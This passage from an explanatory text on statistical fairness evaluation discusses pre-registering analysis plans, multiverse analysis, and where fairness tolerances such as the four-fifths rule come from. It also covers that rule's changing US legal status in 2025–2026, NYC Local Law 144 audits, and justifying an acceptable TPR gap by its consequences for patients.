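An analyst who hasn't registered a measure can compute many and report the most convenient one. Hofman and colleagues give an example from research on how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation.

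After seeing the results, a developer may be tempted to choose the measure with the smallest gap, and a critic the one with the largest. Suppose the true gap equals the tolerance on each of ten independent measures. Each equivalence test then has a 5% chance of a false pass, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

A multiverse analysis is a safeguard for choices that have no single right answer. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. The table shows the results for the earlier example with normally distributed scores, as the shared threshold and the order of the split vary. Each figure is the share of the TPR gap attributed to the threshold.

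| Shared threshold | Compared at group A's FPR | Compared at group B's FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 56% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 44% | 56% |

The order of the split can determine which part looks larger, as in the earlier example, and so can the choice of shared threshold. But both parts are substantial in all eight combinations.

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst still chooses which options to include and can hide an awkward result among many irrelevant ones. The combinations all use the same data, so a finding that appears in six of eight doesn't have a 75% chance of being true. Registering one main analysis and the list of alternatives before seeing the results addresses much of this.

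### Objections to registering a plan

A registered plan may turn out to be wrong. For example, the analyst may discover that one hospital recorded sex incorrectly. The analyst can still change the plan. The second phase of Hofman and colleagues' protocol has a field for changes, and Alseelawi and Aljumaily's public log has the same purpose, so readers can judge whether a change was reasonable. Analysts can also run unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory, and these often produce the hypothesis for the next study.

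A harder objection to answer is that nobody can check what the analyst knew before registering the plan. Many fairness studies use public datasets that researchers have examined for years, and an analyst can run the tests first and register afterwards. A time-stamped plan is weak protection against this. It is safer to have someone else hold the test labels until the plan is public, or to collect new cases after registration.

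A developer can register a bad plan, such as one that allows a gap of 20 points, and pass honestly. But registration makes the allowed gap public before the result is known, so critics can object to it without seeming to react to the result.

### Where tolerances come from

Many tolerances are borrowed, including the two that Huang and Hooker use. One, a 5% difference in price, comes from a draft Colorado insurance regulation. The other, a ratio of 0.80, comes from American employment practice and is now used well outside it.

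Four federal agencies adopted this ratio, known as the four-fifths rule, in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If an employer hires 50% of applicants from the group with the highest hiring rate, it should hire at least 40% from every other group. A lower rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer can answer by showing that the selection method is related to the job. The ratio was meant as a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers.

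A fixed limit on the ratio works badly for small samples. If an employer has ten applicants from each of two groups, and each applicant has an independent 50% chance of being hired, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time, even though the process is fair. The rule can also be lenient for large employers. An employer that hires 50% of one group and 41% of another passes, but with 100,000 applicants per group, the difference is 9,000 jobs.

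The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If a model detects 95% of disease in one group and 76% in another, the ratio of detection rates is exactly 0.8, and the model passes if the minimum is 0.8. But it misses 5% of disease in the first group and 24% in the second, a miss rate nearly five times as high.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the four-fifths figure to different quantities. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, test how much a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, grows when they change a person's data in ways that shouldn't matter. They allow an average ratio of up to 1.25, the inverse of four-fifths. They say the right limit depends on the application and offer this one as a general choice. But a rule about hiring rates is not evidence that a 25% increase in loss is harmless.

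### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The guidelines behind the rule are losing official support in the United States. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without proven intent. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026, Courthouse News) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race.

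The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel rules, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis, which expects the change to have little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive rules. The National Law Review reported that the agency was aiming for final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No news of a final vote had appeared by early December 2026.

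The Civil Rights Act still contains provisions on disparate impact. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying these provisions to automated hiring tools, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they remain one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for such tools. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes the EEOC's agenda as a statement of intent, not a change in existing law. In its bulletin *US federal*, the law firm DLA Piper advises employers to keep monitoring adverse impact.

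Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with automated tools must get an independent audit every year. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected group. Employers must publish these ratios in a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply.

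If the tool produces scores, the auditor counts the share of each group above the median score, which may be far from the employer's actual cut-off. In the first section's table, the ratio between the groups is 0.60 at the median, 0.67 at a cut-off of 0.7 and zero at 0.9. The ratios also don't account for who was qualified, so they can't be used to detect a gap in TPR or to separate its parts.

### Justifying a number

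The familiarity of a tolerance is not evidence that the harm below it is acceptable, though it makes the number easy to defend in a meeting. The same number also means different things on different measures. In the example with normally distributed scores, a tolerance of 0.05 in AUROC would allow a ranking part of more than 11 points in TPR at an FPR of 16%.

A justification for the acceptable gap starts from the gap's consequences. Suppose a screening programme examines 2,000 people from group B who have the disease each year. If the model's TPR is 5 points lower for group B than for group A, it misses 100 more of these people than it would at group A's TPR. That may be acceptable if a doctor reads every scan the same day and finds nearly all of the missed cases, but even a 1-point gap may be too much if people with a negative result are not examined again for two years. Knopov and Shvai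 justify their margin of 0.01 in a similar way. They judged that a smaller improvement would not be worth the extra work of using the more complicated method, though they adopted the margin only when analysing the data.

Testing a strict tolerance requires many cases. Even if both groups have a true TPR of 0.8, a study needs about 27,000 positives per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 1 point, compared with 1,100 for a tolerance of 5 points. A programme that can't collect that many cases should keep the tolerance that the harm to patients justifies and report that the question is undecided.
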